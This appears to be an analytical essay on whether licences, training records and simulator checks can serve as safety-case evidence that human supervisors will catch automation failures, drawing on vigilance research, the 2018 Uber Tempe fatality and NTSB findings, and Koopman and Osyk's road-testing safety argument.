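# Competence of human supervisors in autonomous systems: what qualification and training can and cannot establish as safety evidence

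## What a supervising human must do, and what counts as evidence

Many automated systems have a human supervisor. Pilots watch an autopilot, operators watch the control loops of a chemical plant, drivers watch a car that steers and brakes on its own, and doctors check the output of diagnostic software. The supervisor watches the system, on site or remotely, and the designers expect them to act when the automation fails or signals that it needs help. An intervention is anything the supervisor then does to prevent or limit harm, such as braking, taking the controls, shutting down a process or correcting an output.

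Developers of supervised autonomous systems often have to convince a regulator that the systems are safe, and they usually argue in part that a trained person will catch the automation's errors. As proof, they tend to offer a record such as a licence, a course certificate or a pass mark. People with such records have also been supervising during accidents, as when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Breaking an intervention into its steps helps in judging what a record is worth.

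### Four steps, each of which can fail

A supervisor must notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, choose the right action, and complete that action before the harm occurs. Risk analysts in the nuclear industry use much the same division. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, issued in 2022, is a method for estimating human error probability, the chance that a person fails at a defined task on one occasion. It splits a human action into detection, understanding, decisionmaking and action execution, and adds coordination between teams when, for example, a control room crew depends on colleagues out in the plant. The analyst estimates a probability of failure for each function the action requires, and the action fails if any of them fails.

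The NRC method assesses separately whether operators have enough time to act. The time available is the period from the start of the event to the moment when acting no longer helps, minus the delay before any cue reaches the operators. The time required is the time they need to notice, understand, decide and carry out the action. Both vary from one occasion to the next, so the method treats each as a probability distribution and computes the chance that the time required exceeds the time available. Having enough time on average is therefore not sufficient, because a supervisor who has eight seconds and needs six on average still fails whenever the response takes longer than eight.

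Some invented numbers show how the steps combine. Suppose a supervisor notices a fault in time on 90% of occasions, understands it on 98% of those, and acts correctly on 99% of those (choosing and completing the action count as one step here, for simplicity). The chance of a successful intervention is

0.90 × 0.98 × 0.99 ≈ 0.87

Out of 1,000 faults, the supervisor misses 100, misreads 18, and mishandles about 9. A course that made the supervisor's understanding and skill perfect but didn't improve noticing would raise the success rate from 87% to 90%. Raising the noticing rate from 90% to 95%, with no improvement in understanding or skill, would instead raise the success rate to about 92%.

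In some jobs, better training could prevent most failures. If a loud and unambiguous alarm raises the chance of noticing a fault to 99.9%, the supervisor fails on about 31 faults in 1,000, and perfect knowledge and skill would cut that to one. The safety value of a course therefore depends on which step is weakest in the particular job, which the course certificate doesn't show.

Each percentage in the multiplication applies only to the occasions on which the previous step succeeded. The 98% is how often people understand a fault once they have noticed it in time, on the job, in whatever state the job has left them. A figure taken from a classroom or a simulator, where people had warning, may be too high for someone who looked up one second ago.

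### What the usual tests examine

Most qualifications for supervisory work use some mix of written examination, practical test, simulator check and medical certificate. The table shows which of the four steps each of these assessments normally examines.

| Evidence | Notice | Understand | Choose | Complete in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written exam | No: the question itself points to the problem | Yes, on paper | Yes, with minutes to think | No |
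| Practical test | Briefly, with an examiner present | For whatever comes up on the day | For ordinary situations | Handling skill, seldom in an emergency |
| Simulator check | In part: the candidate expects a fault | For the faults the instructors programmed | For the same faults | Yes, against a clock |
| Medical certificate | Eyesight, hearing, risk of sudden incapacity | Gross impairment only | Gross impairment only | Physical ability to work the controls |

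Of the supervisor's tasks, noticing a fault has the least evidence behind it. These examinations are nearly always announced, so the candidate has probably slept and expects something to go wrong within the hour. A medical certificate establishes that a person can see, but not that they will be watching the right place at 3:50 a.m. An instructor could test noticing by introducing a single unannounced fault in the third hour of a dull simulator session, but each observation would take three hours of simulator time.

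*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on process control, points out that simulators also cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of. Even when engineers can predict a fault, instructors may not know how the plant would behave if that fault has never happened. Bainbridge concluded that training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies, because it cannot teach specific responses to unknown faults. Written procedures cannot cover every possibility either, so managers expect the operator to fill in what is missing. Bainbridge found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then put them in the system "to provide intelligence."

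How good a simulator needs to be depends on what it is used to teach. According to Bainbridge, a primitive one is adequate for teaching the basic behaviour of a process, and simple pictures of a control panel are enough for some kinds of fault recognition, provided the fault is visible once the readings settle and the operator has time to wait for that. Recognising faults that appear only as changes over time requires training on a dynamic simulator, and learning to react quickly and accurately requires a high-fidelity one. A certificate that records "simulator training" without describing the simulator could refer to any of these.

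### Records, measurements and the argument between them

A qualification is a record that a person met set entry, training or test requirements on a given date. A licence is a qualification that an authority issues and that the law requires for a task. Competence is the ability to do a task to a required standard under the conditions in which it must be done. Competence differs from a qualification because it can change after the recorded date and because it refers to the conditions of the real task, which for a supervisor include long periods when nothing happens.

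All this has to be argued in the safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* entry, which comes from Defence Standard 00-56, requires a structured argument that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for the safety of a system in a given use and environment. The definition for automated vehicles in *safety case* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, is similar but uses the standard "acceptably safe." Both definitions tie the argument to a particular use in a particular place. A driving licence earned on public roads is evidence about driving an ordinary car, which is a different use from the one covered by a safety case for a self-driving prototype.

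Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) at the consultancy Adelard explain how such an argument holds together in their safety case templates for autonomous systems. They separate claims (assertions about a property of the system), evidence (the facts) and arguments (the reasoning that links the two). They also ask for a side claim, which states why the evidence supports the claim. They allow substitution, in which the writer replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about an equivalent thing. Someone who supports "the supervisor will intervene in time" with "the supervisor passed the course" is making a substitution, and must then include a side claim that passing the course and intervening in time are equivalent, or near enough for the purpose. A reviewer should look for that side claim first.

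Bloomfield and colleagues call reasons to doubt a claim "defeaters". A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a log in which supervisors missed a fifth of the faults. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for a claim without showing that it is false, as when it turns out that everyone in the simulator study knew a fault was coming. Evidence from qualifications is mostly open to undercutting, because the doubt is usually about whether passing shows how supervisors will perform when they need to intervene, and few people doubt that they passed.

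Evidence of a supervisor's competence can be process evidence or performance evidence. Process evidence, such as attendance sheets, an approved syllabus and signed training records, indicates that required steps were followed. Performance evidence measures how people did on the task itself, in tests or in service, such as the share of inserted faults that supervisors caught and how long they took. A test result is performance evidence about the task in the test. Whether it is also evidence about the job depends on transfer of training, the extent to which people use a skill correctly in a real situation that differs from the one in which they learned it.

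Evidence is objective when someone has recorded it, when others can repeat the observation and check the result, and when it is about the claim being made. A training record meets the first two conditions but not the third, because it is about the course. People sometimes call such a record objective and a measurement of attention soft, which is at least confused and may be backwards. An instructor's remark that a candidate "seems very alert" is roughly about the claim, but nobody can repeat or check it. A time-stamped log of supervisors' responses to unexpected faults would meet all three conditions, although a few trials, however well run, can only loosely bound the failure rate.

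### Why attention fades

Noticing was the weakest step in the invented example, and there are good empirical grounds for that choice. Psychologists have studied watchkeeping in the laboratory since the late 1940s, when N. H. Mackworth had people look or listen for brief, occasional signals over long sessions. Mackworth found a robust decline in detections after the first half hour, and later laboratories found it repeatedly. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research that followed his experiments. Bainbridge concluded from this work that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens, so an automatic alarm has to do the job. That raises the question of who notices when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log does not help much either, since people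 can write down numbers without taking them in.

Klein and Feltmate report that Mackworth reduced or removed the decline with a telephone call, a half-hour break, or feedback on performance. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In a later experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced both the missed signals and the slowing of responses. The remedies that worked changed the task or the timetable. Whoever designs the job and draws up the roster controls these, so a supervisor's licence contains no information about either.

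Telling people to pay attention is common, so its failure deserves more notice than it gets. Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues (2019), in *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?*, reviewed the owners' manuals and publicity for seven car makers' systems that steer and brake but leave the driver responsible for watching the road. The manuals, from around 2017, told drivers to be alert, attentive, mindful, ready and in control. Most of the cars also sounded or displayed a warning after the driver had let go of the wheel, but only General Motors used a camera at the time to check whether the driver was looking.

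Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call the decline one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology and its explanation still an open problem. The explanation matters for what training could do about it. Klein and Feltmate set out three possibilities. Observers may lose sensitivity, becoming less able to tell a signal from the background. They may grow more cautious and not report the doubtful signals they see. Or they may stop attending to the display altogether for a while. Recent work has cast doubt on the loss of sensitivity, in part because observers in many of these studies raise so few false alarms. An instructor could plausibly teach cautious supervisors to speak up sooner, but knowledge of the display does not help supervisors who have stopped attending to it.

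Practice can improve detection. At a 1961 symposium on vigilance, one participant reported that people made more correct detections and fewer false ones from one day to the next. A safety case could fairly include this improvement in general performance, but the result does not show that practice removes the decline within a watch.

Rare targets are harder to detect. An experiment from the 1960s that Klein and Feltmate describe varied how often the target appeared, from 2% to 36% of trials, and people detected a larger share of the targets when they were more common. Good automation fails far less often than once in fifty occasions. Nobody can safely extrapolate from a laboratory display to a fault that occurs once a year, but the result suggests that supervisors would be more likely to miss such a rare fault.

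A recent experiment comes closer to the supervisor's situation. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (Ficarella, Maille and colleagues, 2026) had twelve volunteers watch a simplified aircraft display for about 90 minutes and judge whether each change the autopilot made was correct. The wait between changes ranged from 8 to 92 seconds. The researchers chose the mix of waits so that a change did not become more likely as a wait went on, because that would have made people readier to respond. People responded more slowly after long waits, even though a minute and a half is a very short time for a supervisor to have nothing to do. The result is modest, since it comes from twelve people in their twenties and early thirties. It probably understates the problem, because the analysis left out the trials in which people did not respond at all, about a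 tenth of the total.

### Complacency in experts

Someone watching a single dial can lose vigilance. Automation complacency is the tendency to check a system less because it has usually worked and people trust it. Automation bias is the related tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other available information shows it is wrong. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments on complacency and bias.

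They found that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. It occurs in both novices and experts and "cannot be overcome with simple practice." Automation bias also occurs in both groups, and it affects teams as well as individuals. They made a stronger claim about this bias, that neither training nor instructions can prevent it.

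This is the most awkward finding in the literature for a safety case that rests on qualification, but its scope is limited. The effect occurs in experts, but it may be smaller in them than in beginners. "Simple practice" means doing the task more, so the finding does not rule out benefits from other training, such as sessions in which the automation is deliberately made to fail. The review does rule out inferring from experience alone that a supervisor will not be complacent. Anyone who makes that claim about a supervisor with ten thousand hours needs measurements from supervisors with similar experience.

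Employers who worry about boredom may give the supervisor other work to do or a second system to watch. This relieves the monotony but also creates the competing tasks under which Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency.

### Why skill fades

Bainbridge argued that automation also erodes understanding and action, the steps that courses teach and for which qualification should be the strongest evidence. Physical skills deteriorate without use, particularly the judgement of how much to move a control and when. Studies of process operators had found that experienced operators bring the plant to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot and make it swing around the target. A once-experienced operator who has spent years watching the automation do the work may now be an inexperienced one. On taking over, the operator may set the process swinging, and then cannot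 easily tell whether the readings reflect a fault in the plant or a clumsy correction.

Knowledge also becomes harder to retrieve the less often people use it. Bainbridge gave the example of a subject someone passed an exam in at school and has not thought about since. In her account, this sort of knowledge develops only through use and feedback, and people taught it as classroom theory without suitable practical exercises will probably understand and remember little of it. She also reported a concern that former manual operators were supervising the automated plants of the day with skills that the next generation would have no chance to acquire.

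A supervisor also needs to know what the process is doing at the time, which no course can teach in advance. Operators of manual plants sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn this. A supervisor who has to take over in a hurry has no such preparation. Frizell and Weir (2024), in *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, make the same point about highly automated warships. The automation hands over control when a situation is too complex for it, and there may be no defined correct response. The operator who takes over has not been following events, is out of practice, and may have the task only as a secondary duty. They may first have to find out where in the system the problem is. Frizell and Weir consider intervention under those conditions "perhaps not a realistic prospect" and think designers should avoid creating the role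 where they can.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. She knew of an automated plant where management had to be present at night to stop operators switching the process to manual. Where hands-on control was impossible, she thought simulator practice necessary. Her argument rests on other people's studies, mostly of process plants, and gives no rate at which skill decays, so a safety case cannot use it to set the number of months after which a certificate is out of date. It does establish that the date on the certificate matters and that the relevant record is of recent practice.

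### The case for qualification

Qualification still has value, and the best argument for it uses the same arithmetic. The hypothetical supervisor understood 98% of the faults noticed in time. If an untrained person who understands 60% took over, the chance of success would drop from 87% to 53%. Entry requirements and tests screen out people who lack the basic skill, including those who believe they have it. A medical examination screens out some who could not notice a fault at all. Without that screening, the figures for understanding and action could be anything, and no analyst could defend an estimate.

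A qualification also sets a common minimum. An operator may have hundreds of supervisors, and the safety case has to hold for whoever is on duty. A reviewer can generalise from measurements of a sample of twenty only if the rest met the same requirements, so a developer who relies on performance evidence also needs process evidence.

Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, might need the greatest investment in training because their operators get so little practice. Other researchers seem to agree that training has a place, if not the main one. When Cabrall and colleagues sorted published recommendations for keeping supervisors engaged, about half of the studies proposed measures in the category that includes training and selection. Some 70% or more proposed support for the supervisor's thinking or better use of cues from the surroundings,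 and fewer than 5% proposed removing the supervising role. These figures are counts of recommendations and do not measure how well the recommended measures work.

Licensing also makes individual supervisors accountable, because the issuing authority can investigate them and revoke their licences. That gives them a reason to stay within their limits and to refuse a shift they are not fit for. It may also make them watch more carefully, although Mackworth's result with exhortation is a reason not to assume so. The threat of losing a livelihood is stronger than a request to pay attention, but it too works through motivation, and detections decline even in people who are trying.

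The NRC method offers a way to count this evidence without overstating it. Using its worksheet, the analyst considers training as one of twenty factors that can raise the probability of error. For trained operators in the main control room, the suggested entry is "no impact," on the assumption that they are licensed and adequately trained. Poor training raises the estimate, but a licence does not lower it below the base rate, because the analyst has already assumed that the operators are licensed.

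## The Uber test driver in Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car with a self-driving system still in development, which was driving at the time. Rafaela Vasquez, 44, sat behind the wheel as the fallback test driver, the person who must take over when a prototype self-driving vehicle's automation makes an error. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

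The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had not designed the system to account for pedestrians away from a crosswalk, and it classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. It registered an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had built in a one-second pause at that point to filter out false alarms and let the driver take over, and had designed the system not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent a crash. An alert sounded about 0.2 seconds before impact.

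Uber had also disabled Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking whenever Uber's own system was driving, partly because the two sets of radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated the crash with the factory system switched on, assuming ideal sensors. The simulated car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her path and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. With the factory system off, Uber relied on Vasquez to deal with any pedestrian its software misclassified.

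### A well-qualified driver

Uber had good records of Vasquez's driving history and training. She held an unrestricted Arizona licence and had no reportable crashes in ten years, but she had four traffic violations, the latest for speeding in 2016. Uber hired her in June 2017 and put her through a training programme of at least three weeks. The first week covered company policies and how the car handled. In the second, trainees drove on a closed course, where instructors used motorised dummies to rehearse encounters with pedestrians, including jaywalkers. Trainees also learned the system's limitations and how to sit with their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. They had to pass a written test and a driving test before a final week with a mentor, who decided whether they were ready.

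Vasquez then attended recurrent classes and completed the test route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber never reprimanded her, and it gave her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

Few employers would have a fuller file on a supervisor, and hers showed that instructors had prepared her for the kind of hazard she met. The NTSB concluded that her licence, driving experience and knowledge of the system played no part in the crash. A stricter licence or a longer course on how the system worked would therefore not have addressed a cause of the crash.

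Other parts of Vasquez's file are weaker evidence of competence than they seem. Uber based the award on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, and a driver could score well on all three without watching the road. The 73 runs count as experience, but they don't establish how closely she watched, and each uneventful run gave her another reason to trust the car. In a statement attached to the report, Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, asked why anyone would behave as Vasquez did and gave the 73 successful trips as his answer.

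### What the cameras recorded

The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes before the crash. According to the NTSB's analysis of video from a driver-facing camera, Vasquez spent 34% of that time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same section of Mill Avenue during the previous lap. In the nearly three minutes before impact she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds.

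Streaming records showed that a television show played on Vasquez's account for the whole drive. She told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using Uber's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet had logged no input. Investigators found no evidence of fatigue, and she had been on duty in the car for only about 45 minutes.

She last looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up again about one second before it. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

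Vasquez had responded properly to an alarm earlier in the same trip. A little over 19 minutes before the crash, the system signalled that it was disengaging. She took control three seconds later, logged the event and re-engaged the system. One routine handover is weak evidence of her skill, but it shows that she understood a problem and acted on it once an alarm had drawn her attention. The system gave no alarm about Herzberg until it was too late to help, so Vasquez had to notice her unaided.

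The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have been able to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Nothing blocked the view of Herzberg in the 5.6 seconds before impact, but the car was at first still coming out of a curve, where drivers do not usually look beyond their own lane. The NTSB thought that even an attentive driver might not have noticed her until the road straightened, 3.9 seconds before impact. It calculated that such a driver could still have stopped in time by braking fully within the next 1.9 seconds.

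The NTSB's margin seems cautious. It appears to subtract the full 2.1 seconds that the car needed to stop, although a braking car covers only about half the distance it would at constant speed. On the same figures, full braking a little over one second before impact would have been just enough, which leaves an attentive driver nearly three seconds to react after the end of the curve. Vasquez took three seconds to respond to the earlier alarm, though she may have had no reason to hurry then. An attentive supervisor had a good chance of avoiding the collision, but one who looked up with one second left had almost no chance.

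### What Uber knew about its drivers

When Vasquez began her training, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road from the driver's seat, and the other sat beside the driver and logged events on a laptop. In September and October 2017 Uber merged the two jobs. A new tablet had made the logging simpler, and the company could run more cars with one person in each. The NTSB pointed out that a second person could also spot hazards and remind the driver of the job. The lone driver also had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet.

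Uber could have made up for some of this by checking the camera footage. It told investigators that managers spot-checked videos at random, but also that the checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of misconduct. It could not document how often managers checked, because it kept a record only when they found an infraction. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 it identified 18 drivers who had broken the rule against using a phone, and it dismissed nine and retrained nine. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed footage of Vasquez before the crash.

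Those 18 drivers matter more to a safety case than anything in Vasquez's file. Uber checked so little that 18 must be a minimum, and the drivers had presumably passed the same kind of course as she had. Their violations were, in Bloomfield and colleagues' terms, a rebutting defeater for the claim that trained drivers watch the road, and Uber had this evidence before the crash. Retraining half of the offenders treated the problem as one of knowledge, although a rule against using a phone takes little training to learn. Vasquez's clean disciplinary record was open to an undercutting defeater, because such a record is weak evidence if nobody has checked what the driver does.

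Uber's wider record is some evidence that its drivers were competent. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, its test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. The test car was the striking vehicle in only two. It hit a bent bollard in one, and in the other it hit a parked car after the driver took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle. This is a reasonable record for prototypes in city traffic. But Uber had two people in each car for most of that period, and the figures do not separate crashes the drivers prevented from situations the software handled by itself.

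### A personal failing or a predictable one

The NTSB gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber contributed by assessing risks inadequately, overseeing its drivers ineffectively, and having no adequate means of dealing with automation complacency, all because of a poor safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing.

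This ordering is open to the criticism that the NTSB treated a predictable human limit as a personal failing, and the report's own analysis supports that criticism. The NTSB described the driver's prolonged distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency", and said of monitoring automation for failures that "humans are very poor at this task". If the effect is typical, a developer that puts one person in the seat and does not check on them should expect it. Landsberg came close to saying this when he called the crash "predictable and avoidable". He also saw complacency in Uber's management, because it had dropped the second person when testing seemed to be going well.

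Vasquez's conduct nevertheless went well beyond a lapse of attention. Mackworth's volunteers missed signals they were trying to detect, whereas a television show streamed on Vasquez's phone for the whole drive, although she knew that Uber prohibited phones. The laboratory research therefore does not show that any driver in her seat would have done the same.

How much blame the driver deserves is for a court to decide and makes little difference to a safety case. The analyst has to estimate how often the person in the seat will fail to notice a hazard, whether through misconduct or drifting attention. Uber had evidence that its drivers sometimes used their phones, and it had removed the colleague most likely to see them do it.

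Prosecutors originally charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, a felony with a minimum prison sentence of one year, according to ABC15's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) records that she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment on 28 July 2023 and that the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Under the plea agreement, the offence would become a misdemeanour if she completed the probation. The case gives little support for relying on accountability as a safeguard. Uber's rules already allowed it to dismiss operators for using a phone at the wheel, but such a penalty does little to deter operators who are unlikely to be caught.

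### More qualification and more monitoring

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. According to the NTSB, Uber had by then added to the drivers' qualifications, increased its monitoring of them, and changed both the job and the car.

| | Before the crash | From December 2018 | Type of change |
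|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training | At least three weeks, with written and driving tests | At least three weeks, including 30 hours of instruction and evaluation, with written and driving tests | Qualification |
| Later training | Recurrent classes | Annual recertification and remedial training | Qualification |
| People in the car | One | Two | Monitoring |
| Driver-facing camera | Managers rarely reviewed the video | A chime after several seconds of looking away, and a report to a supervisor | Monitoring |
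| Time at the wheel | Up to 10 hours, with a break after 4.5 at most | Up to 4 hours a shift, with a break after 2 | Job |
| Volvo's emergency braking | Off in autonomous mode | On | Car |

The new course added material on distraction, fatigue and communication between the two people in the car, and existing drivers had to take at least 30 hours of extra training. But its outline resembled the old one, and a reviewer comparing only the certificates from before and after the crash would have found little difference.

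The monitoring changed far more. A chime might have made Vasquez look up a second or two sooner the last time she looked down, but the monitoring would probably have helped more on the previous lap, when her 26.5-second look would have triggered a report to a supervisor, who could have discovered the phone. Over months, such reports would also have given Uber performance evidence on how often each driver looked away and for how long.

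This kind of camera measures where a driver's eyes point, but a driver can look at the road without noticing what is there. The NTSB said the second person and the cameras only began to address the deficiencies in oversight. It did not measure how much less often drivers looked away afterwards.

Three of the NTSB's six recommendations concern inattention, and none of the six involves a harder test or a longer course for drivers. The NTSB asked the federal road safety regulator to assess whether developers adequately monitor their drivers' engagement, and asked Arizona and other states to require a plan for managing inattentive drivers before allowing vehicle tests.

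Under guidance Pennsylvania published in July 2018, a developer that wanted to test above 25 mph needed either a second person in the front of the car or enhanced training for a lone driver. Members of the task force that wrote the guidance told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had influenced them. But the Tempe evidence doesn't support treating training as a substitute for a second observer, because a lone driver who is better at handling emergencies can still watch a television show. By the time of the NTSB's report, every developer testing in Pennsylvania was using two people.

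### The industry's advice in 2019

Published guidance on road testing had been available to Uber for three years before the crash. In March 2015, SAE International, an engineering standards body, issued J3018, a recommended practice for road tests of prototype self-driving vehicles. Its topics included the training and oversight of test drivers, but the NTSB noted that it set no performance criteria or test procedures. The September 2019 version defines a fallback test driver as a person "specially trained and skilled in supervising" prototype vehicles in traffic.

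More detailed advice followed in November 2019, the month the NTSB adopted its report. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019) is a voluntary guide from an industry group, written to complement J3018. It applies to tests of systems meant eventually to drive without human supervision, at least within set conditions. It recommends that candidates have at least three years' driving experience and no serious moving violations in the past three years. It also recommends that recruiters run drug and background checks, and use interviews and questionnaires to find people who are interested in the technology but not naively confident in it.

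The recommended training moves from the classroom to a closed course and then to supervised driving on public roads, much as Uber's did. An important part is fault injection, in which instructors deliberately make the system fail or put it in situations it can't handle, so that the trainee has to intervene. Instructors may do this on a closed course or in a simulator, but never on public roads. The consortium also recommends frequent, random exercises to make drivers more aware of their own attention, and refresher courses in skills they rarely use.

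Fault injection probably works well for teaching drivers to understand faults and act on them. Like an announced simulator check, it provides less evidence of whether they will notice a fault. The guide also sets no minimum share of injected faults that a driver must catch, so two companies could both follow it and end up with drivers of very different ability.

The guide combines training with other safeguards. It recommends a 15-minute break after every two hours of automated driving as a baseline, and prohibits personal devices while the vehicle is moving. It also says companies should use some form of driver monitoring, with real-time warnings or, without them, regular reviews of the recordings. If Uber had followed that last recommendation in 2017, someone would have been reviewing Vasquez's footage.

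The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium also warned that a test driver's job gets harder as the technology improves. When failures become rarer, drivers have to stay vigilant for longer between them, and a run of successful tests does not reduce the need to watch. Koopman and Osyk had made the same point in a formal argument about failure rates earlier that year. A driver who qualified when the car needed help every hour will hold the same certificate a year later, but may have a much harder job if the car then needs help only once a month.

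The consortium applies this reasoning only in part. It says that driver monitoring may become more important as the system matures, and that companies should consider the system's maturity when setting working hours. But it recommends a second person in the car only for early-stage testing, when frequent faults help keep the driver alert. Uber went from two people in the car to one when it thought testing was going well, and a company that followed the consortium's advice could remove the second person just as the driver's attention was becoming least reliable.

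### Test drivers in 2026

Developers still use test drivers, and regulators still require them for some tests. California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles in April 2026. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations* requires a test driver in the vehicle under the first permit. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that developers must complete 50,000 test miles at each phase, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles.

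California's regulator, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), also rewrote its definition of the test driver's job. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the driver must monitor the surroundings, the vehicle's responses and the automated system's driving, and be able to take over immediately. The definition describes the job well, but a developer still needs evidence that drivers can keep doing it for a whole shift.

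The same rules end a long-standing requirement to report disengagements, the occasions when the driver or the system switched off autonomous mode. The DMV decided that these reports gave no meaningful insight into safety because they included precautionary and routine takeovers. Developers must now report cases in which a test driver takes over because a malfunction has left the system unable to drive reliably. The new reports probably measure the car better, but they are still an incomplete measure of the driver because, like the old ones, they leave out the times a driver should have taken over and did not. Most of those lapses pass without incident, as when Vasquez looked down for 26.5 seconds on the previous lap in Tempe.

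When California requires a safety case, the developer must describe it and explain how the evidence supports it, but does not have to submit all the evidence because, according to the California DMV, the material can be technical and voluminous. A developer could therefore make a claim about its test drivers to the regulator without submitting any measurements of their attention, unless officials ask for them.

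Singapore's test vehicles also have people on board. In Punggol, a district in the north-east, their work includes learning to drive left-hand-drive vehicles and giving feedback on how the vehicle performs, according to CNA's *Autonomous vehicle safety operators debunk misconceptions* (2026). In November 2026 the Land Transport Authority told the transport company Grab to pause some of its testing there after a vehicle testing a new route had a near miss with a schoolgirl, according to CNA's *LTA directs Grab to pause some AV testing after near miss* (2026).

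The authority's first quarterly report on autonomous vehicles, published in December, covered seven incidents since July, according to *Seven autonomous vehicle incidents flagged in LTA's first report* (Lim, 2026). None caused death or injury, and the authorities considered two to be in breach of traffic rules. A low incident count is reassuring about the testing programme, but it could result from alert operators or from software that seldom needed them. To tell these apart, a regulator would need to know how many faults required intervention and how many of those the operators caught.

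## A safety argument for test drivers by Koopman and Osyk

In *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Osyk (2019) had already built a safety case around those two numbers: how often the automation fails and how often the supervisor deals with the failure. The article appeared in April 2019, about a year after the Tempe crash and seven months before the NTSB's report on it.

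Koopman and Osyk treat a prototype and its driver as one combined system. Developers test prototypes on the road partly to find out where the software fails, so they have to assume in the safety case that it will. Other road users depend on the driver to make up for those failures. The developer therefore has to show that the driver and car together are safe enough, and an obvious benchmark is an ordinary driver in an ordinary car. Koopman and Osyk thought such a safety case could make road testing more transparent. Developers would not need to reveal much about the software, because most of the safety case concerns the driver.

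### Three claims about the driver and the car

According to Koopman and Osyk, a credible safety case must show that the supervisor is alert and can respond to a failure in time, that the supervisor manages the failure adequately, and that the automation fails in a pattern people can supervise. Training records support each of these claims to a different degree.

Training and qualification show that drivers know they must watch the road, and perhaps that they reacted quickly on the day of the test. In *Road Testing Safety Metrics (Metrics Episode 3)* (2020), Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out that a driver who pays attention on test day may not keep it up through six months of dull daily testing. Refresher courses help, but a company has to measure drivers' attention through whole shifts to know whether they are good enough. Some companies were running two-hour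 shifts at the time. Koopman thought that might suit ordinary driving, but that decades of research pointed to shorter shifts for supervising automation, maybe only 30 minutes. He left the right length open and asked whether those companies had data to show that two hours was acceptable.

Whether a driver responds in time also depends on the car. A driver who reliably brakes within two seconds of a fault on a test track is fast enough for a prototype that drifts slowly out of its lane, but far too slow for one that swerves. Only records from the vehicle show how much time its real failures leave the driver.

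Training records are most useful for the claim that the driver manages failures adequately. An instructor can stage a failure on a closed course and see whether the trainee brakes, steers or makes things worse. Koopman wanted figures from the road even for this claim. A driver who takes over and changes lanes may have known that the blind spot was clear or may have been lucky, and the outcome doesn't show which. He suggested measuring the accuracy of interventions, or how often drivers do the right thing for the right reason. The figure would never reach 100%, but the developer could compare it with what the safety goal requires.

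Managing a failure also depends on the vehicle, because even a skilled driver can't do it if the automation keeps control when they turn the wheel. Koopman recommended designing the takeover mechanism to ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, and recording every time a driver tried to take over and the vehicle did not respond. This part of the claim needs engineering evidence, since a driver's certificate doesn't show that the takeover mechanism works.

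The claim about the pattern of failures is the most original of the three. It is almost entirely about the car, so a company with superb drivers could still be unable to support it. Koopman and Osyk asked for an "appropriate" failure profile rather than a low failure rate, because both the kind of failure and its frequency affect how well a person can supervise. The evidence would be a log of how often each kind of failure occurs, what the driver could see or hear at the time, and how many seconds the driver had to react. Training helps if it teaches drivers the software's weak points, as Uber's course did, but that knowledge is only reliable for the version they trained on.

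### Why better automation can make a test more dangerous

The arithmetic behind the argument is one multiplication:

unhandled failures per mile = automation failures per mile × share of failures the supervisor does not handle

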